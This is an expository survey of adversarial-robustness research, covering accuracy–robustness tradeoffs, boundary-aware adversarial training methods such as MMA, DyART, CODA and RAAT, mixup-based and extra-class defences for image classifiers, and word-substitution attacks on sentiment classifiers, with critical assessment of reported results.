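Zhang and colleagues showed that natural error and robust error can conflict by constructing a case in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1. The correct class alternates between negative and positive in stretches of length ε. A classifier that follows this pattern has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase that error, so its robust error is also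 50%, the lowest possible.

The perturbation budget in this example is so large that the attacker can move any input into a region where the correct answer is different, so the altered inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Real photographs are probably not like this. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Yang and others (2020), in which images of different classes in several common datasets were usually more than 2ε apart. With that much separation, a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist, so the loss of accuracy must come from how networks learn or from their training data.

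Adversarial training lowers test accuracy partly because the network loses fragile features, which become unreliable under attack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares training budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 on medical images. Test accuracy was consistently slightly lower at the larger budget, which the paper attributes to fewer features remaining reliable under attack. Networks trained on fragile features alone still performed well above chance.

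Another possible cause is that the network is too simple for the boundary it needs. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) credits this idea to Nakkiran. It also builds on a proof that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty that roughly measures how much boundary runs through regions containing data. A classifier can lower such a penalty by cutting across corners of the boundary, which leaves the examples in those corners on the wrong side.

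Robust boundaries may also take more data to learn. Wang and colleagues describe a result by Schmidt and others for two bell-shaped clusters in $d$ dimensions. One labelled example can be enough to train a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error, but a robust classifier needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a stricter limit for a broad family of data distributions. For a certain range of attack sizes, no learning method can reduce both its ordinary error and its robust error at the best possible rates as the training set grows. These attack sizes shrink as the data increases, so the theorem does not determine how much ordinary accuracy a classifier must lose to resist attacks of size 8/255 when trained on 50,000 photographs.

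### Generating images near the boundary

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, argued that any one attack finds only some of the directions in which an image can cross the boundary. Images spread along the boundary, they reasoned, would represent almost all of them. To make such images they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator produces an image of a requested class, and they added a penalty to its usual loss $L_G$:

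$$L_G + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[KL\big(U \,\Vert\, p(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the output of the classifier to be repaired, and $U$ gives every class the same probability. The penalty falls as the classifier becomes less certain. This draws the generated images to the boundary when there are two classes, but when there are ten it draws them towards points where all ten are equally probable. Most of the boundary between two of those classes, such as cats and dogs, is far from any such point.

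Sun and colleagues then trained the classifier further on a mixture of real and generated images, labelling each generated image with the class they had requested. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack searches for a small L2 change. Defensive distillation is an older defence that trains a network on another network's probabilities.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, 8 steps | CW |
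|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 23.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 76.2% | 54.3% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| Defensive distillation | 84.9% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Boundary GAN | 80.9% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.7% |

The 80.2% in the last row is hard to believe. PGD lowered the network's accuracy by less than one point, and the result is above even the 75.28% that the 2026 *VanillaBench* leader keeps under AutoAttack. The distillation row shows how such a figure can arise. PGD barely lowered the distilled network's accuracy because it could not find a useful gradient, but CW then fooled the network on every image. Sun and colleagues also searched for the smallest successful change to each image, but this check missed the distilled network's weakness. The average change was 1.84 for the distilled network, 0.41 for PGD training and 2.00 for their own method. AutoAttack appeared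 only a year later, and eight steps of PGD were too weak a test to support the claim.

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, looked for the boundary in feature space. They fitted a linear support vector machine to the features of 20 to 200 images and took the direction $d$ perpendicular to its boundary. A separate generator had learned to turn features back into images. For an image with features $z$, they produced

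$$\hat{x} = G(z + \varepsilon\, \beta\, d)$$

where $G$ is the generator, β weights the features by importance, and ε here sets the distance moved in feature space. They kept the original label and continued training the classifier on the results.

On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 9.44% on a fixed set of PGD examples and from 1.77% to 21.67% on FGSM examples. On house numbers, it rose by 2.2 points on PGD examples and 4.4 points on FGSM examples. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, it fell slightly on both.

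Even these modest gains probably overstate the repair, because Zhou and colleagues made the attacked images against the original network and reused them on the repaired one. A real attacker would attack the repaired network directly. They also made their training examples from test images, which casts doubt on the small rise in clean accuracy from 99.13% to 99.34%. Labels can also become wrong as images approach the boundary. On a path from 0 to 5, Zhou and colleagues describe the digits nearest the boundary as difficult even for people, yet they recommend adding such images to the training set. The weak results may also have another cause, because Siddiqui and Breuel's later experiments on layers traced most of the fault to layers well before the one whose boundary Zhou and colleagues followed.

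### Matching the attack to the distance

A fixed budget treats all images alike, although some lie much closer to the boundary than others. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives each image its own budget, equal to its current distance from the boundary. If the smallest change that fools the network is 3/255 for one image and 10/255 for another, training alters the first by 3/255 and the second by 10/255. Training then lowers the loss at the point where the image crosses the boundary, and Ding and colleagues proved that this increases the distance. Training with a fixed budget raises only a bound on the distance, and sometimes this is an upper bound, which can rise while the distance stays the same. Images that the network misclassifies have no distance to extend, so MMA trains on them unaltered.

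The reasoning behind MMA is attractive, but its later scores are disappointing. Wang and colleagues collected results for one CIFAR-10 architecture, where MMA had an accuracy of 85.5% on clean images and 37.2% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training with a fixed budget and weights averaged over time was 2 points less accurate on clean images, at 83.5%, but nearly 13 points more accurate under attack, at 49.9%.

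Moving the boundary away from one image can also bring it closer to another. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* tracks this with a speed for each training image, the rate at which its distance to the boundary changes during training. The speed is negative when the boundary approaches. The accompanying method, DyART, tries to give priority to images that are already close. If $R$ is an image's distance, its loss is

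$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{for } R < \gamma, \qquad 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

This term applies only to correctly classified images, so DyART starts with ordinary training. To save computation, it measures the distance to a "soft" boundary, which replaces the highest rival score with a smooth combination of all the rival scores. The combination is never lower than the highest rival score, so the soft boundary lies on the image's side of the real one.

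In a test on the same network and batch of images, the decision boundary moved toward a smaller share of the images within 8/255 of it under DyART than under adversarial training. DyART also had higher robust accuracy at every perturbation budget tested, but lower clean accuracy.

### Which part of DyART does the work

In 2025, Brooks and colleagues tested DyART's components by adding them in various combinations to an older, simpler margin method by Elsayed and others. The older method estimates each distance once, by dividing the score gap by its slope, and penalises any distance $R$ below a minimum γ by the shortfall, $\gamma - R$. Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 each time. For each method, the table shows the version that did best under APGD-CE with a budget of 8/255. APGD-CE is an improved form of PGD and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. λ is the weight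 of the margin term in the total loss.

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| – with ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| – and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| – and exponential loss, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple margin loss with iterative distance search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
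| – and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The best simple variant beats DyART by almost 16 points under APGD-CE alone, but it has almost no robustness under AutoAttack, where DyART keeps nearly all of its score. The simple variants evidently made APGD-CE's search harder without moving the boundary far enough from the images.

Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's results to its gradient. Changing the weights alters both the score gap and the slope, but the simple method treats the slope as constant, so training can increase the estimated distance without changing the true distance. DyART instead uses a formula for how the true distance to the soft boundary changes with the weights. This explanation is plausible, but no row of the table isolates the gradient's effect by removing it while keeping all of DyART's other components.

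The DyART paper also concludes that penalising small distances more heavily helps a great deal, but the evidence for this is weak. With the paper's settings, α = 3 and γ = 16/255, the exponential is almost flat, so an image on the boundary influences the weights only about 1.2 times as strongly as one at the cutoff. At λ = 25, the exponential loss did slightly worse than the simple one. The jump to 49.26% came when λ was raised from 25 to 1,000, and the paper never tests the simple loss with λ above 25.

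DyART's results depend heavily on its settings. The version with the highest clean accuracy classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.01%. The robust version's clean accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. Brooks and colleagues left out the weight averaging and ten million synthetic images that the original method used, and they did not train a VGG-16 with standard adversarial training. Their comparison therefore does not show whether controlling the boundary's movement is worth the extra complexity.

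### Learning from the previous epoch

As adversarial training goes on, fewer training images remain easy to attack, and the network learns less from those that resist. *Decision Boundary-aware Data Augmentation for Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes CODA, a method that uses information saved from the previous epoch, or pass through the training data, to generate new examples close to the current boundary. A closely related method in *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (2021) generates such examples by interpolating between training examples.

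Plain mixup also produces blended images that lie between classes, but an attack can still flip a higher share of the examples CODA produces. CODA also counteracts a side effect of mixup, which trains a network to change its prediction gradually from one class to the next. Chen and colleagues consider this gradual change useful for clean accuracy but harmful for robustness, because a robust network's prediction should stay constant throughout the region around each class. They report that CODA improved robustness with several forms of adversarial training and on several datasets.

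Mahdi and colleagues use the previous epoch differently, to stop the network from forgetting earlier adversarial examples. Adversarial training discards its altered images after each epoch, and as the network adapts to new ones, the boundary can move back across the old ones. The team plotted the boundary after epoch 116 on a toy problem with two inputs. It fitted the adversarial examples from that epoch, but the network made more errors on those from epoch 115.

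MemLoss keeps the adversarial examples from one epoch and, in the next, penalizes the network if its predictions for them differ from its predictions for the clean images. The penalty gives more weight to examples that the network now gets wrong. Added to TRADES on CIFAR-10, MemLoss raised clean accuracy from 82.85% to 83.08% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.84% to 49.79%. Saving examples from more than one earlier epoch did not improve these results. Both gains are small, but MemLoss needs no extra computation to generate the examples it reuses.

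### More weight or less

DyART, CODA, GAIRAT and MAIL are all based on the idea that training should emphasize examples near the boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL do this by weighting those examples more heavily in the loss. The argument is that an attacker will flip the labels of these images first, and that these images determine where the boundary goes.

Others have drawn the opposite conclusion. MMA reduces the perturbation for images near the boundary. HAT (helper-based adversarial training) uses helper examples to keep the boundary from moving further than it needs to. TE (temporal ensembling) is based on the idea that a label of 100% "cat" is too confident for every altered version of an image that already lies close to "dog". A network forced to fit such labels may memorise them by distorting its boundary, so TE also pulls each prediction towards an average of the network's earlier ones.

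Scores from the literature do not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues give these figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Method | Treatment of examples near the boundary | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | same as others | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| MAIL | more weight | 60.74% | 22.44% |
| MMA | smaller perturbation | 60.60% | 18.40% |
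| HAT | limited margin | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| TE | softer targets | 56.45% | 26.30% |

MAIL and MMA treat examples near the boundary in opposite ways, yet both have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than standard adversarial training. Most of the figures come from different laboratories with different training recipes, and those differences may affect accuracy more than the treatment of boundary examples does. Mahdi and colleagues trained models with both HAT and adversarial training themselves, and HAT was more accurate on clean images (55.99% against 54.94%) and under attack (21.74% against 21.04%).

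### Weakening the attack on boundary samples

Wang and colleagues tested the disputed assumption directly in April 2026. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255, but left misclassified images unaltered. They divided the correctly classified images into boundary samples, which an attack could make the model misclassify with a tenth of that perturbation (0.8/255), and the rest. In further runs, they reduced the perturbation for one group to 0.8/255 or to zero and attacked the other group at full strength.

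Weakening the attack on boundary samples hardly changed the final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images seriously reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues infer that a full-strength attack on an image so close to the boundary only complicates the boundary, without producing a pattern that the network can generalise.

Group size may explain much of the contrast. In their later experiments, standard adversarial training of the same architecture gave 82.92% clean accuracy and 51.81% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. If that 31-point loss grew linearly with the attack budget, an attack of 0.8/255 would change the predictions on only about 3% of test images. Exempting 3% of the training set from the full attack should make little difference, whichever images are chosen, while exempting nearly all the rest amounts to abandoning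 adversarial training. A fairer control would weaken the attack on an equal number of the other images, chosen at random.

The experiment is evidence against the claim that the images closest to the boundary need a full-strength attack for the network to become robust. It is much weaker evidence about methods that give nearby images more weight, because Wang and colleagues only reduced the size of the perturbation. They never increased it or changed the weight of the example in the loss. DyART's cutoff of 16/255 is also twenty times theirs, so most of the images that DyART works on would fall into their other group, for which a strong attack proved essential.

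### Robust alignment

Wang and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy on a mismatch between pixels and features. Standard adversarial training requires the same answer for an image and all its altered versions, which encourages the network to ignore the alterations altogether. They would rather let the features follow the change as long as the answer stays the same. In their ideal, which they call robust alignment, moving a fraction μ of the way from an image $x$ to its adversarial version $x'$ moves the features $h$ in every layer by the same fraction:

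$$h(x + \mu(x'-x)) - h(x) = \mu\,\big[h(x') - h(x)\big], \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1$$

Meeting this condition does not make a network robust, because a purely linear network meets it exactly no matter how close its decision boundary is to the data. Wang and colleagues present the condition as a guiding idea and use a more practical method for training.

Their method, RAAT, attacks boundary samples with only 0.8/255 and the remaining correctly classified images with the full 8/255. It also adds an interpolation term for correctly classified images. From each image, it makes two variants $x_1$ and $x_2$ by random cropping and flipping, attacks both to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$, and blends the results. The term penalises the difference between the prediction for the blend and the blend of the clean predictions:

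$$JS\Big(p\big(\beta x_1' + (1-\beta)x_2'\big),\;\; \beta\, p(x_1) + (1-\beta)\, p(x_2)\Big)$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the divergence used in TRADES, and the proportion β is random. Because both variants show the same cat, their blend still has an obvious correct label, unlike a blend of a cat and a dog.

Wang and colleagues prove that for smooth networks this term penalises curvature and higher-order bending. However, the proof applies in the limit as the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, where the attack also vanishes. At a budget of 8/255, the term also penalises the change in predictions caused by the attack, much as TRADES does, and this may be its main benefit.

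The table compares RAAT with standard adversarial training and with Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains the network to make similar predictions on the attacked versions of two variants but does not blend them. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
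|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |

RAAT improves on standard adversarial training in every row, on both measures, so robustness can improve without lowering clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger recent method. On CIFAR-10, with a slightly different ResNet, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

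It is less clear how much of this comes from the boundary samples. When Wang and colleagues tried the two parts of RAAT separately on CIFAR-10, each raised both clean and robust accuracy. But the loss function they give applies the weaker attack to any image that the network misclassifies at 0.8/255. This includes images that it misclassifies without any attack, which probably outnumber the boundary samples late in training. The benefit of the weaker attack may come largely from these images. If so, it would support MMA's practice of not attacking misclassified images more than any theory about boundary samples.

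RAAT's lead over Cons-AT is also small. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it is 0.27 points on clean images and 0.22 under AutoAttack, about the size of the variation between runs. RAAT leads by 1.70 points under the CW attack, but most of that lead disappears under AutoAttack, which is stronger.

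## Training image classifiers on mixtures of inputs

Adversarial training is slow because it computes new adversarial examples for every batch. Averaging two training images takes almost no computation, and if the images belong to different classes, the line between them has to cross a decision boundary. Several groups have therefore tried to repair networks by training on these mixtures. They differ in how they label an image that is half cat and half dog. Some blend the two labels, and others assign the image to an extra class that means "none of these".

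### Blended labels

Hongyi Zhang and three co-authors published mixup in 2018. For each pair of training examples, it draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and mixes the inputs and labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,x_2, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\,y_2$$

A label here is a list of probabilities, (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". With λ = 0.7, a pixel value of 0.9 in the cat picture and 0.2 in the dog picture becomes 0.69, and the label becomes (0.7, 0.3). The usual loss on the mixture is then

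$$-0.7 \log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \log p_{\text{dog}}$$

For a mixture of 70% cat image and 30% dog image, the cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network answers exactly 70% cat and 30% dog. An answer of 99% cat and 1% dog gives a loss of 1.39. Over many pairs and weights, mixup trains the network to change its probabilities at a constant rate along the line between two images, with the boundary at the midpoint. Ordinary training sets no targets between the images, so the network may jump from one near-certain answer to the other anywhere along that line. The blended label is a convention, and Collins and colleagues found that people's judgements of a mixture often differ from its ratio.

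### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how gradual this change is. For two inputs $x_r$ and $x_s$ that the network assigns to classes $i$ and $j$, let $g(x) = p_i(x) - p_j(x)$ be the gap between the two probabilities. The thickness is the average length of the part of the line on which this gap lies between two chosen levels, α and β:

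$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x_r - x_s\rVert \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}\big[\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\big]\,dt\Big], \qquad x(t) = t\,x_r + (1-t)\,x_s$$

They set α to 0 and β to 0.75. If the two classes share all the probability, this range runs from an even split to 87.5% against 12.5%. A network that followed the mixup rule perfectly would be in this range from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.875, so its boundary would be about 1.9 units thick on a line of length 5. If the network instead switched from one near-certain answer to the other within 0.1 units, its boundary would be at most 0.1 units thick.

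The experiments measured boundary thickness along a line from a random training image to an adversarial version of it, made by 20 steps of PGD and limited to an L2 distance of 1. On CIFAR-10, mixup gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. Accuracy on images damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts followed the same order.

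Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 adversarially while varying five common techniques, including the learning rate, early stopping and two penalties on the weights. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and overfit less to the attacked training images. Estimates of the distance to the boundary did not separate the better networks from the worse ones. Yang and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. A new network learned less from the altered images if the network used to alter them had a thicker boundary. They take this as a sign that thick boundaries leave fewer fragile features.

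These are correlations, and thickness also depends on how confident the network is. For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula reduces to

$$\Theta = \frac{\ln 7}{\lVert w \rVert_2} \approx \frac{1.95}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

provided the line is long enough to cover the whole range. As with the logit margin, rescaling the scores changes the thickness without moving the boundary. Weight decay may thicken boundaries partly in this trivial way, but rescaling cannot explain the gains in robust accuracy.

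### The directions that mixing leaves free

Yang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest mixup loss has the thickest decision boundary in the worst case, which is the range of probabilities that gives the thinnest boundary. This network's predicted probability changes at a constant rate along the line between two training inputs, so all probability ranges of equal width cover equal shares of the line. The guarantee applies only to the lines that mixup trains on, and an attacker can choose inputs off those lines.

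A small example shows how much room that gives. Suppose every cat lies at (1, 0) and every dog at (0, 0), and the network's probability gap between "cat" and "dog" is

$$g = 2x_1 - 1 + k\,x_2$$

capped at −1 and 1. Every mixture has $x_2 = 0$, so the gap is $2\lambda - 1$, exactly as mixup requires, whatever the value of $k$. But the cats are $1/\sqrt{4+k^2}$ away from the boundary, which is 0.5 for $k = 0$ and only 0.025 for $k = 40$. Mixup training cannot distinguish these two networks. The second has the kind of tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin described.

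Real images vary in many more directions, but there is still plenty of room around them. The table gives the accuracies Yang and colleagues reported for a ResNet-18. The transferred attack uses images made to fool a different network. PGD here is a white-box attack, which uses the gradients of the network under test.

| Training | Clean | Damaged images | Transferred attack, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
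|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 25.7% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 60.1% | 6.7% | 1.5% |

Noisy mixup, their own extension of mixup, sometimes replaces one of the two images with pure random noise, which has its own class, "NONE". An image that is 60% cat and 40% noise is labeled 60% "cat" and 40% "NONE". The aim is to thicken the boundary between clean images and images with any kind of damage.

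Noisy mixup substantially improves accuracy under the transferred attack, but most of the gain disappears under white-box PGD. The noisy mixup model kept 11.7% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD, while the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues kept 51.8% under ten steps at 8/255. Noisy mixup reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. In the same setting on CIFAR-100, adversarial training reached only 57.6% on clean images.

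Mixing hidden features instead of pixels has a similar limit. *Manifold Mixup* reports that this smooths decision boundaries at several layers and improves robustness to single-step attacks. But Mądry and colleagues showed that a network can resist single-step attacks and still have no resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack.

### Mixing inside an image generator

*Boost Off/On-Manifold Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning with Latent Representation Mixup* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces LarepMixup, a method for mixing images that gives more natural-looking results than averaging their pixels. It uses StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. For each training image, LarepMixup starts from a random code and adjusts it until the generator's output resembles the image. It then combines the codes of two or three images and generates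 a new image from the result.

There are two ways to mix images by combining their codes, which are the vectors that represent them. Convex mixing takes a weighted average of the codes and blends the labels with the same weights. Mask mixing copies each entry of the new code from one of the images' codes, so a code with 300 entries from a cat and 212 from a dog is labeled 59% "cat" and 41% "dog". An already trained network then trains further on the original images and the mixtures.

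Huang and colleagues tested the networks with ordinary pixel attacks and with on-manifold attacks, which change the latent code $z$ within a budget η:

$$\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert \le \eta} L\big(G(z+\zeta),\, y\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator and $\zeta$ is the change to the code. The result tends to be a plausible picture instead of a photograph with noise on it. However, a large change to the code can alter what the picture shows, making the original label wrong.

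On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, LarepMixup networks were more accurate than ordinary ones under both PGD and its on-manifold version at all five budgets tested, with little change in clean accuracy. The gain under PGD was largest at a budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. Accuracy also rose on images altered by fog, snow, elastic distortion and JPEG compression. On larger photographs, convex mixing was clearly better than mask mixing against on-manifold attacks, but the two performed similarly against pixel attacks. This may be because averaging two codes is more likely to produce a realistic image than splicing them.

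Huang and colleagues also report that LarepMixup was more accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, both on clean images and on images attacked with a PGD budget of 0.05. On SVHN, it was more accurate only on clean images. The comparison probably favors LarepMixup, because adversarial training received only as many adversarial examples as LarepMixup received mixtures, instead of new ones for every batch. The CIFAR-10 result would be remarkable for a method that never uses an adversarial example, given that plain mixup kept only 2.0% accuracy at a smaller budget. It needs to be repeated against adversarial training in its usual form.

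### An extra class for the space in between

A network with ten classes assigns every possible input to one of them, including the many that are far from any training image. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, argue that this causes both adversarial examples and confident answers to unrelated pictures. They add an extra "dustbin" class, which lets the network reject an input.

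They filled the class with 15,000 photographs of things outside the ten classes and 15,000 midpoints, each the even average of a correctly classified image and its nearest neighbour in feature space from another class. They also tried adversarial examples made by iterative FGSM, which is essentially PGD. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the network misclassified without rejecting. The attacked images were generated using a separately trained network.

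| Attack | No extra class | Midpoints | Unrelated photographs | Midpoints and photographs | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 8.1% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| FGSM | 63.8% | 54.1% | 31.3% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 48.8% | 35.7% | 32.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 43.2% | 40.4% | 22.6% | 16.9% | 39.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 57.5% | 43.5% | 35.0% | 21.5% | 54.0% |

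Training on midpoints alone helped only moderately on photographs, and less than training on pictures unrelated to the boundary between any two classes. It helped much more on handwritten digits, cutting the error rate under DeepFool from 98.1% to 12.1%. The network trained to reject adversarial examples rejected every FGSM-type image but hardly improved against the other attacks. Combining midpoints and photographs worked best overall, but the network then rejected 8.7% of clean images, and its clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.7%.

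These are all transferred attacks, which noisy mixup also resisted well. For white-box attacks, Abbasi and colleagues moved images along the attack directions and counted how often they entered the dustbin class or a wrong class. The images entered the dustbin class more often, and they took this as a sign that attacks become harder. But an attacker submits only the final image, so the attack can still succeed if a wrong class lies beyond the dustbin region and within the perturbation budget ε. The dustbin class therefore protects an image only if it covers all the space within ε that would otherwise belong to wrong classes. Even then, the attacker may be able to make the system reject a valid image.

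### PadNet and AdvMix

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Barton, Jatho and Berzins (2021) propose treating the sparsely populated space between dense regions of data as a "barrier class". They hypothesise that this could improve resistance to adversarial examples in general, and note that none of the earlier defences had survived counter-testing. PadNet, an algorithm from Barton's 2018 dissertation, similarly adds a class to catch adversarial examples.

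Andrianopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Neural Network Defenses with Adversarial Mixup*, built a variant called AdvMix. It mixes each clean image $x$ with its own adversarial version $x'$, adds random noise $n$, and labels the result "none of the above":

$$\tilde x = a\,x + (1-a)\,x' + n, \qquad 0.2 \le a \le 0.8$$

Ignoring the noise, with $a = 0.8$ and an attack of 8/255, the mixture differs from the clean image by at most 1.6/255. A person would still call it a cat, so the label means "someone has tampered with this". The reject region also starts right next to the data, whereas Abbasi and colleagues placed theirs halfway to another class.

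Andrianopoulos trained nine such networks, using different attacks to make the mixtures, and tested them on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Eight attacks, run for ten iterations each, had an average success rate of 68.5% against an ordinary network and 5.3% against the most resistant AdvMix network. Both networks classified 91% of clean images correctly. Under each attack, the AdvMix network classified at most 6% of the altered images correctly and rejected most of the others. Clean accuracy reached 95% in another AdvMix network, but that network had the highest average attack success rate of the nine, 21.6%.

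In the AdvMix tests, the ordinary network kept 89% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 85% under a thousand, with perturbations of about 8/255. With perturbations of that size, PGD reduced Crawford and colleagues' standard network to 0.7% accuracy. PGD evidently was not working properly here, so its failure against AdvMix is weak evidence that AdvMix is robust.

AutoAttack succeeded on 96% of the images against the ordinary network and on 43% to 87% against the AdvMix networks, including 60% against the one with the best average. For every network, the correct answers and the successful attacks add up to 100%, so the extra class caught none of AutoAttack's images, unless the count treated rejections as successes. AutoAttack had its lowest success rate, 43%, against the only network whose training attacks tried to avoid the extra class half the time. An adaptive attack would also try to avoid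 that class. The 43% is based on only 100 images, so it has a standard error of about five points.

### Mixing attacked images

The mixing methods with better evidence under white-box attack also search for the worst change around each input, or place a bound on it. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) did this in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*. Each step attacks two images to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$, mixes the clean pair and the attacked pair with the same weight, and averages the two losses:

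$$\tfrac12\, L\big(\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2,\; \tilde y\big) + \tfrac12\, L\big(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2',\; \tilde y\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.6% to 87.7%. The interpolated version kept it at 93.6% while retaining the robustness of adversarial training. Mixing may not account for all of this improvement, because half of the training loss is computed on clean images. The result also predates AutoAttack. The interpolation term of Wang and colleagues is likewise applied to attacked images, and it brought much smaller gains.

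*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) trains with computed bounds instead of an attack. Its method, Interval MixUp, surrounds each mixture with a box of possible changes and computes limits on the network's scores over the whole box. Training then lowers the loss for the worst scores within those limits, which covers directions of change that plain mixup does not constrain. Full-sized boxes made the network worse, so Interval MixUp shrinks them near the decision boundary. In tests with PGD and AutoAttack on networks that learn a series of tasks one after another, Krukowski and colleagues report accuracy under attack up to twice that of earlier methods for this setting.

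## Sentiment classifiers: finding and repairing weak points in text

A sentiment classifier labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. Attackers can fool it by replacing words with synonyms, much as they fool an image classifier by changing pixels. As with image classifiers, researchers have tried to repair it by training on the altered examples. The results range from no improvement to almost complete resistance. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers searched for altered texts. This search is harder than altering images because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can.

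### Words as vectors

A network computes with numbers, so it looks up each word in a table of vectors, which are usually 100 to 300 numbers long. GloVe, a widely used table, gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The rest of the network processes these vectors much as an image network processes pixels, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors.

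An attacker who follows that gradient will usually land on a point that corresponds to no word, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words occupies only 30,000 points in a 300-dimensional space. For example, no word lies halfway between "dull" and "slow", so the attacker can't put that point in a review.

Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, tried to turn such points back into text. An encoder converted a news article into a vector, FGSM shifted the vector slightly, and a decoder wrote a new article from the result. But the decoder changed the content even without an attack, turning a report on American cyclists winning Olympic medals into one about Indian cricket. Sooksatra and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the classifier assigned the new article to another topic, so some successes could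 be cases where the topic had changed and the classifier was right.

Replacing whole words avoids the decoder, but a replacement can reverse the sentiment. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so ordinary word vectors often place them close together. If "never dull" becomes "always dull", the classifier should change its answer. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) therefore used "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted in an extra processing step so that a word's nearest neighbours are its synonyms. They considered the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5 and used a language model to remove those that did not fit the sentence.

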